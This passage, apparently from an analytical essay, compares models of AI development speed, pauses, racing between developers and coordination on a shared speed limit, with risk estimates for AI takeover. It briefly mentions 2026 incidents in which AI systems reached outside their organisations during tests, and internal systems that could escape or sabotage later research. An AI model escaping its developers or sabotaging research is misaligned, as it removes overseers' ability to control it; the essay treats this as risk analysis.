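If safety research achieves nothing, a steady slowdown only adds months of exposure. The total step hazard stays the same because the developer still makes the same advances. Gan (2026) calculates in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that cutting the research share to 7.7% would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 80%.

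Requiring developers to do their research with older AI models would raise the risk by almost 17 percentage points. This rule slows research most at the end of the takeoff, so it lengthens the time that the most dangerous systems are in use. Delay at that stage therefore helps most if advanced AI makes safety research much more productive, as the AI Futures Project expects, and does the most harm if it doesn't. Gan compared the rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. The effect of the older-models rule ranged from raising the risk by 12 points to lowering it by 36. A pause that moved the freed compute into safety research lowered the risk in all ten, by 21 to 68 points.

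Delay can also fail to reduce risk when safety research works well. Suppose a system's danger doesn't depend on its capability, and advancing adds no danger of its own. If knowledge grows at a steady rate, the hazard on any given date is the same for a fast developer and a slow one, but the slow one is exposed for longer. Learning therefore justifies a slowdown only if there is also some greater danger ahead for the new knowledge to reduce.

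In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) apply similar reasoning to technology in general. They point out that standing still is safe only if no existing technology is dangerous, and they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". An earlier version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives two reasons. Faster growth means less time at each level of technology, and it sooner makes society rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

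Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion does not imply that AI developers should hurry, because the 2024 version concerns an acceleration of all technology at once, including the technologies that protect people. Someone could accept everything they say about growth as a whole and still propose to slow AI development while safety research continues, since that would change the balance between the two. Their argument does count against stopping everything, because people would still live with the dangerous systems they already had and would learn nothing about making them safer.

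### Compute that builds up during a pause

The most common objection to pausing AI development is that chips would keep accumulating. Developers would resume with far more compute than they had when they stopped, and AI could then improve very suddenly. AI Futures Project warns that this could happen if an international agreement left a lot of compute unused for years and then collapsed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

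Under Gan's assumptions, the developer has four times the compute after a year's pause, which doubles the speed of its research. If it then goes back to using half of its compute for research, it completes the takeoff in about 11 months rather than 18.

In the model, a year's pause at the beginning lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything during it. The pause adds only 0.03 to H because the first system is fairly safe, while rushing past the dangerous later systems subtracts 0.20. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because a much more dangerous system is in use while the developer waits.

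This result depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. A developer that moves twice as fast then has twice the step hazard for half as long, which leaves the total unchanged. If the hazard instead rises with the square of the speed, doubling the speed makes it four times as high for half as long, so the total doubles. That seems more realistic for a developer that has less time to test each system before it builds the next. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner making the same point, that bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves their total risk unchanged unless the hazard grows more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

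But a developer doesn't have to use all the compute it has accumulated. After a year's pause, it could follow the original 18-month schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety research. The danger of a jump is therefore an argument for limits that continue after the pause and against agreements that might end abruptly.

### What time buys

The case for delay depends more on the rate of safety learning than on any other number in these models, and Gan notes that nobody has measured that rate in units of hazard. To show how much this uncertainty matters, he considers a rule that keeps the monthly hazard below about 0.05. If safety research were half as productive as he assumes, following the rule would delay the takeoff by 25 months. If it were a quarter as productive, the delay would be 52 months.

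The rate could be close to zero, because progress in alignment may depend mostly on access to more capable systems. Results from weak systems often can't show how strong ones will behave, and strong systems may be needed as researchers as well as objects of study. If so, slowing AI development would slow alignment research too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing to build AGI but presents this as one of the better arguments on the other side.

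This argument is a better reason for choosing carefully when to slow down than for never slowing down. In its extreme form, it implies that safety knowledge depends only on the capability developers have reached, so a slow developer would know no more at each stage than a fast one and would just be exposed for longer. That is implausible, because people need time to test a new system, understand the results and fix what they find, and they have less of that time when the developer has already moved on to the next system.

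Bostrom accepts much of it and recommends developing AGI quickly, then pausing before deploying it widely. He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress before AGI and very rapid progress for some weeks or months afterwards, because researchers can then study the real system. He assumes progress stays fast for about another year, until the easier problems run out. In his model, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years for a wide range of starting risks. Like Gan's rate of learning, this sequence is an informed guess.

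Bostrom's recommendation also assumes that the finished system is fairly harmless before launch. In his model, AI itself can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it, although he does consider a rise in deaths from other causes around that time. Gan's state hazard covers any system in use, including an unreleased one used inside the company, which could still escape or sabotage later research. The 2026 incidents, in which AI systems reached outside organisations during tests, suggest that developers should not assume an unreleased system is safe.

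A developer who takes more time can make a system safer and also learn how safe it already is. Bostrom models this learning with repeated tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. A developer learns little from one test, since a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five and one with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten. But extremely dangerous systems fail repeatedly. The best policy is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to wait when a test goes badly.

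The effect of a pause also depends on what developers do during it. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal would make companies spend all their compute on serving customers until the government had a better rule ready. That would stop new advances and the step hazard they bring, but existing systems would remain in use. Safety research would have no compute, so on Gan's assumptions safety knowledge would grow only half as fast.

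OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work after the incidents of 2026. In Gan's model, a month of ordinary safety research lowers later hazard by about 8%, so general research during a brief pause reduces risk only a little. A brief pause can still help developers repair a specific fault, such as a weak barrier between a test and the internet. It helps less with faults that nobody has found yet, which are more worrying in systems that could take over.

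### How long it is worth waiting

Even if delay reliably lowers the risk from AI, it has downsides that Gan's model leaves out. Bostrom considers only people alive today. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and another 1,400 if it arrives safely and ends ageing. Under these assumptions, launching it immediately gives them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

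Few people face a choice between now and never, so his calculations about timing are more useful. On the same assumptions, if the risk today is 50% and safety research cuts it by 10% a year, the best time to launch is in about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 19%. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, the best time is less than two years away. If research cuts it by only 1% a year, the best time is now. Waiting a year would improve the odds by half a percentage point, but about 2.5% of people would die in the meantime, half of whom would otherwise have lived to benefit. The best wait is therefore short when safety research is very fast or very slow, and longest when its speed is in between.

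The best wait is much longer for someone who mainly cares whether civilisation survives. In Binder's model, this person weighs the safety gained by waiting against the chance that some other catastrophe happens first. If that chance is 0.1% a year and research still cuts a 50% risk by 10% a year, it is best to wait about 38 years, until the risk is just under 1%. The earlier result of nine years assumes the same risk from AI and the same rate of progress, so the two results differ only because of what each person is trying to protect.

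Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to accept. He also warned that selfish people who value their own survival would accept a higher risk, so sharing safety methods with them might not always lower the risk.

Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go worse than these calculations suggest. For example, it might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered, produce rules that create paperwork without reducing danger, or push the work into military programmes. These possibilities don't show that a well-designed pause would fail, but the calculated benefit assumes that the pause works as intended.

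### Where the probabilities come from

Published estimates of the risk range from 5% to 75%, partly because they are estimates of different things. AI Futures Project used a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if a takeoff happens at full speed. The group gave this figure "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. Gan notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave the same figure in 2025 for a takeoff with almost no safety effort.

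For a lower estimate, Gan uses 25%, the chance the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. That estimate includes futures in which nobody builds such AI this century, or in which people build it slowly and carefully, so it is compatible with a 75% risk during a full-speed takeoff. If such a takeoff has a one-in-three chance of happening by 2100 and is the only route to a takeover, the overall risk is 25%.

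Surveys of AI researchers produce medians of 5% to 10%, but they too ask about the future as it may turn out, rather than about a full-speed takeoff. Someone who put the overall risk at 10% could still agree with the 75% figure for a full-speed takeoff if they thought such a takeoff had only about a 13% chance. A median also doesn't show how many respondents gave much higher figures.

For a decision about speed, the relevant risk estimate assumes the takeoff is under way, because that is when developers would be choosing how fast to go. Estimates that average over many possible futures are too low for this purpose, though nobody knows by how much. The difference greatly affects the value of delay. Slowing down enough to finish one month later lowers the risk by about two percentage points if the risk at full speed is 75%, and by a little over one if it is 25%.

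## Compare what rivals do with what a common rule would do

In most of the examples so far, each developer's risk was fixed in advance and then combined with the others. But developers consider their rivals when they decide how long to test a system and how fast to build the next one. Several models describe this rivalry, and in all of them developers who choose for themselves take more risk than they would under a common rule, meaning a single speed limit that binds everybody. The models differ on whether adding a third or fourth rival increases the risk.

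### The most optimistic developer decides

The unilateralist's curse can lead developers to take too many risks even if none of them is selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain that one willing person is enough for a step to be taken, so the decision depends on whoever has the highest estimate of its value. For example, many people in mid-nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. Thomas Austin did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

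Suppose each developer's estimate is the step's true value u plus a random error, and let F(d) be the probability that an error is no larger than d. When u is negative, a developer correctly holds back with probability F(−u). All N developers hold back with probability F(−u)ᴺ if their errors are independent, so at least one goes ahead with probability

1 − F(−u)ᴺ.

Suppose developers' estimates of a step's value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1. One developer alone would go ahead 16% of the time. With four developers, at least one goes ahead half the time, and with five, 58% of the time. No individual is biased towards action, but the most optimistic of five overestimates the step's value by 1.16 on average.

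Here the developers all face the same gamble, whereas five developers each drawing a ball from the urn would be taking five separate ones. Suppose the step has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe and would turn out the same way whoever took it. The collective risk is then about 5% with one developer and 17% with five, and it can never exceed 30%. Five independent gambles with a 30% risk each would have a collective risk of 83%.

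The remedies differ too. If the five developers averaged their estimates and acted on the result, they would take the bad step only 1.3% of the time. Averaging doesn't help when each developer has correctly judged that its own separate gamble is worth taking for itself. It also works only if the developers' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same misleading test, they go ahead 16% of the time whether or not they average their estimates.

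Developers who can't talk to one another can still require a margin of safety before they act. Auction bidders do something similar when they bid below their own estimates, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated most. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best margin when the value of a step is as uncertain as the errors in judging it. Each developer should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two developers, or 1 when there are four. Four developers who followed this rule would take the step worth −1 about 9% of the time instead of 50%, though they would also miss some good steps. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses this reasoning to argue against treating the curse as a flaw in every group. That seems right, but a developer can set the margin only if it has some idea how many others could act, and AI companies keep much of their work secret.

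Another essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not bear out their case for conformity. This is a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, but it is weaker for irreversible catastrophes, because a mistake that left no survivors could not appear in the historical record.

The same arithmetic applies when any one party can block a step. A treaty that needs every country's signature can fail because the government with the lowest opinion of it refuses to sign, even if the treaty is a good idea.

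### Racing for first place

Competition adds a motive to take risks that a developer knows are bad for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which N teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe. Enmity, e, measures how much each team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a catastrophe.

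Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each such win, in place of a rival's, is worth s × e. The cut also costs it ε in the 1/N of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(eN),

and the risk of catastrophe is 1 − μ/(eN), or zero if μ is at least eN. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

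With μ and enmity e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Only the first team to finish determines the outcome, so adding teams would not change the risk if each team's safety were fixed. The risk rises only because teams take less care when they have more rivals. Halving e removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

More information often makes the race more dangerous. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the risks are:

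| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leading team that knows a rival is close behind. But adding teams can lower the risk. If μ is 6, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others.

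In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) question two of the original model's assumptions: that the slightest lead guarantees victory, and that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If luck plays a larger part, telling teams where they stand can make the race safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. If the loser's AI is dangerous too, the race becomes riskier, partly because trailing teams tend to be the ones cutting corners.

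### When the most reckless developer sets the standard

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) drops the assumption that only the winner matters. In its model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its own system. Looser restrictions make the system stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. That point is the same for all developers, so the risk depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

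A developer that is stricter than the others gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match theirs. In equilibrium, all the developers are equally strict, however differently they weigh victory against catastrophe. The most reckless developer determines which levels of strictness can last, because it has the most to gain from loosening its restrictions further.

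Let w be the value that this developer puts on winning, on a scale where catastrophe is a loss of 1 and surviving without winning is worth 0. Let α be the responsiveness of the contest, so that with two rivals a system 1% stronger than the other has odds of 1.01 to the power α. If each step towards looser restrictions adds the same amount of risk, the lowest risk that can last is

1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + w/N)/(αw)],

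unless removing all restrictions would carry less risk than this. With w = 0.1, which makes a catastrophe ten times as bad as winning is good, the formula gives:

| Number of rivals | Risk if α = 3 | Risk if α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |

These are the best outcomes that rivals can sustain. Abandoning all restrictions is also always an equilibrium, because once everybody has done so, nobody gains by restoring them alone. A developer with no rivals would take no risk in this example, since it would win anyway.

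If four of the five developers in the last row become ten times less eager to win, the risk stays at 32%. If the fifth does too, the risk falls to 4.6%. Persuading most of an industry to care about safety may therefore achieve little while one developer remains eager to win.

This result depends on all the developers failing together. If their failures were partly independent, a careful developer would reduce the danger by restricting its own system, even if a rival were reckless, so its preferences would affect the collective risk.

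The level of risk people will accept can also change. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk igniting the atmosphere and ending human life. He later said he would stop only if the chance of this exceeded about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model.

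### Why those behind take bigger risks

Rivals that value winning equally can still choose different levels of risk. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader of a research race chooses a safe technology and the follower a risky one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* reaches a similar conclusion about followers in a two-stage race.

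Suppose one developer is two months ahead of another. Each can use a careful method, whose results have a standard deviation of half a month, or a bold one, with a standard deviation of two months. Both methods yield the same average progress. If the results are independent and normally distributed, the laggard overtakes the leader 0.2% of the time when both are careful, and 17% of the time when only the laggard is bold. The leader has no reason to switch to the bold method too, since that would raise the laggard's chance to 24%.

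Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, find that patient competitors play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. They also give a condition under which both competitors take risks when the race is close.

The laggard also has a reason to choose a different method from the leader's. Suppose both developers use the same bold method and their results have a correlation of 0.8. The laggard then overtakes the leader only 6% of the time, because whatever speeds up one usually speeds up the other. An unrelated, equally uncertain method gives it a 19% chance, even if that method is half a month slower on average. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) describes this trade, in which a laggard accepts a less promising path to be less correlated with the leader. Rivalry may therefore make developers' gambles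 more independent than we would expect from the methods they share, which raises the collective risk when one failure is enough for catastrophe.

The variance in these models is variance in progress, and a bold research method need not be more likely to cause a catastrophe. In an ordinary contest to invent a product, society may even want more boldness. Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, finds that competing firms take less risk than is best for society. The danger arises when the bold method saves time by skipping safety work. A laggard with almost no other chance of winning may find this attractive, and people outside the company would bear nearly all of the harm if it went wrong.

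### The price of a month in a race

Gan's model of the takeoff, used earlier for a single developer, also covers several rivals. Each of N developers chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its systems more capable, and every developer uses 5% for safety research. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, each keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a commercial prize worth Π.

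Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how much the contest rewards speed. Gan uses κ = 0.075, so a developer a year ahead of both its rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

To see when a developer would slow down, let V, the value of a month, be the amount by which the industry's cumulative hazard would fall if every developer slowed its research enough to finish a month later. Now suppose only one developer does so.

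- Its own systems account for 1/N of the hazard, so the total falls by V/N.
- Its payoff arrives a month later, which costs it a fraction r, the monthly discount rate.
- Its chance of winning, which is 1/N in an even race, falls by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). This costs it a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain.

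The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the point where the race settles:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, everyone finishes a month later. The hazard falls by the full V, and nobody loses ground, because the prize still goes to one of them. The developers' joint payoff is then highest where

V = r.

With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth half of the total, the race settles at V = 8.3% a month. A racing developer will wait another month only if a month's wait by everyone would lower cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, about one thirty-third as much. Since V is larger at faster speeds in this calibration, racing developers stop slowing down much sooner.

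| Who sets the speed | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff in months | Probability of catastrophe | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five rivals | 95% | 14.6 | 81% | 0.15 |
| Three rivals | 50% | 18 | 75% | 0.19 |
| Two rivals | 11% | 27.7 | 53% | 0.25 |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% | 0.25 |
| Three rivals, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 | 11.8% | 0.10 |
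| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% | 0.05 |

The 18 months and the 75% for three rivals are assumptions carried over from the single-developer version, and Gan chose κ so that three rivals would spend half of their compute on research. The other rows follow from those choices. His working paper is unreviewed, and he describes the calibration as illustrative.

The 69-month figure deserves particular caution because it assumes that safety researchers keep learning at the same rate for almost six years, by which time their knowledge has made every system nearly 400 times less dangerous than it would otherwise have been. Computing power also has to grow almost 3,000-fold, since the developers spend so little of it on research. The 30-month rule requires a thirteenfold reduction in danger, which is still a large assumption but a smaller one. Both common rules also maximise the developers' own profits.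 Counting everyone else who would die in a catastrophe would justify more delay, and counting customers who would benefit from better AI would justify less.

The contest for the prize and the shared hazard reinforce each other. If speed brought no advantage in the contest, the risk would fall from 75% to about 12%. If developers still competed for the prize but each gave N times as much weight to the hazard from its own speed, the risk would fall to 33%. Both changes together would cut it to about 6%. When a developer counts only 1/N of the hazard, every private reason for hurrying, including the prize, becomes N times as strong, so a policy that weakens either motive also weakens the effect of the other.

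### What a common rule does to the variance

Limiting the delay to 12 months cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, but raises the variance from 0.19 to 0.25 because 47% is closer to an even chance. The full common rule lowers both the probability and the variance. Adding a fourth rival lowers the variance from 0.19 to 0.15, but only because it makes catastrophe more likely.

The forum commenter thought that poor coordination lowers the variance. On these numbers, that would be true for a delay of up to a year but not for the full rule.

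When the risk starts below 50%, the conflict disappears because lowering the risk also lowers the variance. Gan also fits the model to a 25% probability of catastrophe for three racing developers. The variance is again 0.19, and the common rule cuts the probability to 3.8% and the variance to about 0.04.

The lower figure also weakens the case that the prize causes the race. At 75%, the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing, averaged over the order in which one removes the two causes. At 25%, it accounts for 44%. Developers need less incentive to ignore a smaller danger. If the probability at full speed were below about 12%, ordinary impatience and counting only one's own share of the hazard would be enough to make three developers spend half of their compute on research.

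### Whether an added developer is an added gamble

Gan's main results assume that five developers together are as dangerous as two at the same speed, with each newcomer taking over part of the existing danger instead of adding its own. The risk rises from 53% with two rivals to 75% with three and 81% with four only because each developer chooses to go faster.

One could instead hold each developer's risk fixed, so that each new developer adds another dangerous project. With three developers, a total risk of 75% means that each has a risk of 37%, since 1 − 0.63³ is 75%. If a fourth joined at the same speed, the total would rise to 84%, and a fifth would raise it to 90%. These figures assume that the gambles are independent and that one failure is enough to cause disaster.

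The developers would not keep the same speed, however. When Gan fixes each one's hazard at a third of the original total, the race settles at

V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N) × Π/(Π + NB).

With a prize three times the value of each business, the right-hand side is 7.5% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Developers race hardest when there are three. With more than three, each has a smaller chance of winning the prize, but its own speed adds just as much hazard.

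Developers therefore choose the same speed whether there are two of them or five, putting between 25% and 50% of compute into research. At those speeds, the collective risk rises from between 51% and 60% with two developers to between 83% and 90% with five, solely because there are more gambles.

This choice also helps explain why the models disagree about the effect of extra rivals. In Polborn's model, a developer that causes a catastrophe dies no matter how many others die with it, so having more rivals doesn't make it discount the danger its own recklessness adds. The same is true in the version of Gan's model that fixes each developer's hazard. In both cases, adding rivals eventually makes each developer less reckless. In Gan's main version, each new rival shrinks every developer's share of the danger, and developers respond by going faster.

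For AI, holding each developer's hazard constant seems more realistic when a newcomer buys its own chips and trains its own systems. Holding the total hazard constant fits better when companies divide a limited supply of chips and researchers, so that a new company makes the others smaller. Neither version fits a merger that pools everyone's chips into one faster project, because Gan gives each developer the same amount of compute regardless of how many developers there are.

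### More safety work, faster racing

Making every developer do more safety research lowers the risk, but it also encourages them to speed up. Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% of compute to 25%. Three rivals respond by moving all the compute they used to serve customers into capability research, which rises from 50% to 75%. The risk falls from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would reduce the risk to about 4%.

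Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it taught people a quarter more, the risk would fall to 63% at the original speed. But racing developers would increase their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk would fall only to 66%. In the cases Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the benefit. Most of the benefit remains, so this is no reason to neglect safety research. But anyone who assumes that developers won't change their speed will overestimate a new method's value.

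Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but sets no limit on speed. In the model, such measures can lower the risk by improving safety work, but each developer still gains as much as before from arriving early.

How strongly developers respond depends on the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes three rivals settle on spending half of their compute on research. With κ still at 0.075 and a nine-month takeoff, the developers raise research to its maximum and finish in seven months with a 77% risk. When danger accumulates that quickly, each developer can reduce its exposure by getting through the takeoff sooner, which offsets part of what it would gain by waiting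 to learn more.

### Open source as a substitute for a rule

Gan finds that racing developers would slow to the pace of a common rule if each published all its capability findings immediately. Every developer would then build on the same frontier, so none could get ahead by doing more research.

Publication would also change how each developer weighs the danger. If one of N developers does a little more research, it moves the shared frontier forward by 1/N as much as if everyone did the same. This brings its own arrival forward and raises the industry's hazard in the same proportion. The 1/N cancels when the developer compares the two effects, leaving V = r. This is the same condition as under the common rule, but no authority has to set each developer's speed.

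This depends on publication being complete and immediate. A developer that publishes three months late keeps a three-month lead, which brings back part of the race. Private research has the same effect, and developers would be strongly tempted to hide valuable discoveries. A government could perhaps require publication, but it would have to detect findings that a company had hidden, which may be no easier than enforcing a limit on speed. The condition also determines only the total amount of research, so some developers could do most of it while others did very little.

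The model includes the danger of systems that escape their makers' control. It leaves out people who might deliberately use published findings to cause harm, and foreign rivals who could read the findings without publishing their own.

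## Check whether coordination would hold and what happens if only some join

In Gan's model of racing developers, a shared rule cuts the collective risk from 75% to about 6%, but only if everyone follows it. At the slow pace the rule sets, each developer could still gain by speeding up. So someone has to enforce the rule, or the developers need their own reasons to follow it.

### When self-interest is enough

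Developers who can watch one another may have such a reason. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking developers who can change their speed at any moment to anything from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced developer stays at or below the threshold. Once that developer passes it, both face a common hazard that either stays constant or grows with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both developers' profits.

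Each developer's profit grows at a rate α for every unit of its own progress and shrinks at a smaller rate β for every unit of its rival's. A developer "paces" if it advances exactly as fast as the threshold, and "races" if it advances at full speed. Suppose the two are level and on the threshold, the hazard above it is a constant λ, and the discount rate is r. If both pace, their profits grow at a rate g(α − β), and each business is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times its current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow at α − β but may end at any time, so each business is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Racing is worth more to both when

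λ < (1 − g)(α − β).

Below this cutoff joint pacing can't last, because either developer can secure at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever the other does.

Another cutoff determines whether racing can last. Suppose one developer is on the threshold and slightly ahead of a rival that always races. The rival's progress costs the leader the same amount whatever the leader does. By pacing, the leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α in its own profits and avoids the hazard λ. It therefore gains by slowing down, at least until the rival catches up, when

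λ > (1 − g)α.

Between the two cutoffs, either racing or pacing can last.

For example, if g = 0.5, α = 1, β = 0.5 and the discount rate is 0.6 a year, the cutoffs are 0.25 and 0.5 a year.

| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can last | Risk over five years of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 | Racing | 63% |
| 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | Either | 86% |
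| 0.6 | 2.9 | 1.4 | Pacing | 95% |

(The values are multiples of each developer's current yearly profit.)

In the first row, both developers race even though they know this brings a 63% chance of disaster, because the only loss they weigh in the model is their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also cared about the harm to everyone else.

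An informal understanding can help most in the middle row, where both developers earn more if both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. A developer that slows down while its rival keeps racing is safer for a short time but loses its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing such a rival does about 1.5% worse by slowing down until the rival catches up than by racing from the start. If both expect restraint, however, a simple threat can maintain it without a signed agreement. Each developer paces as long as the other does, and races forever after any departure.

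Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. With g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.1. Making the systems less dangerous can make it harder. If the hazard above the threshold fell from 0.4 to 0.2, two developers who had been pacing at no risk would start to race. This is a more extreme version of the pattern in Gan's model, where better safety research leads developers to speed up but most of the research's benefit remains.

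If capability is already far above the threshold at the start, the leader would also keep racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. Developers therefore have to reach this kind of understanding early, but nobody can measure how far above the threshold today's systems are, if they are above it at all.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the leading developer's position, so the second developer adds no separate gamble. It can raise the risk by hurrying the leader or overtaking it, but a distant follower adds no risk, however careless it is. If every developer's system can escape on its own, as the weakest-link formula assumes, the model leaves out both the danger from the follower and the good it could do by slowing down.

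Voluntary restraint is also more likely to hold in this model than in Gan's, because developers here can respond to each other at any time. In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share for the whole takeoff and can't punish a rival who speeds up. Real companies can respond to their rivals, but only to the actions they can see.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Companies use their newest systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay L between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival knows nothing about the capability. A developer that secretly races can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

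In the example above, with a hazard of 0.4 a year, pacing holds if the delay is at most about 27 months. With a hazard of 0.3, which is closer to the lower cutoff, a delay of just over seven months is enough to make it fail. Pacing can hold under any delay if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, and can't hold at all if the hazard is below the lower one.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having outside evaluators work inside the company. The evaluators would have to disclose their findings, since rivals would learn nothing from a confidential audit.

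### Experiments with a shared loss

These developers are also assumed to know exactly where the danger begins. Experiments in which groups must cooperate to avoid a shared loss suggest that whether coordination holds depends heavily on this assumption.

Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, gave students in groups of six €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay nothing, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everybody kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, everybody lost the rest with a probability the students knew in advance. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

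| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Expected money left if all pay €20 | Expected money left if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At the highest risk, cooperation was worth five times as much as doing nothing, but half of the groups still failed. At the lowest risk, it made sense for students to keep their money. People were more willing to cooperate when the danger was greater, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they were much less reliable than two perfectly rational developers would be.

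In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let groups of ten make non-binding proposals and pledges before contributing chips to avert a loss. When the groups knew that they needed 150 chips, most succeeded. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when they knew only that the target was between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed.

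This is because a known target makes each person's contribution decisive. If a group is one chip short, that chip saves everybody from the loss. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, a chip within that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point. When each person stands to lose €15, a €1 chip is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the person deciding whether to pay for it, who will usually keep the money.

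AI developers face an uncertain threshold, since nobody knows how capable a system must be to take over. A treaty could replace this unknown danger point with a definite limit, and inspectors could check whether anyone had crossed it. But crossing the limit is not itself a disaster, so a developer could still reason that a small breach adds little risk, which is why the agreement would also need penalties for breaches.

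We should be careful about applying these results to AI. The players were students with a few tens of euros at stake, and ten groups per condition is a small sample. There are fewer leading AI companies than players in some of these groups, and the companies deal with each other for years, which probably helps them coordinate. On the other hand, the students had no prize for finishing first. They could also make up for a free rider by paying more, whereas careful developers can't make up for a reckless one if a single failure is fatal.

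### When one developer slows down alone

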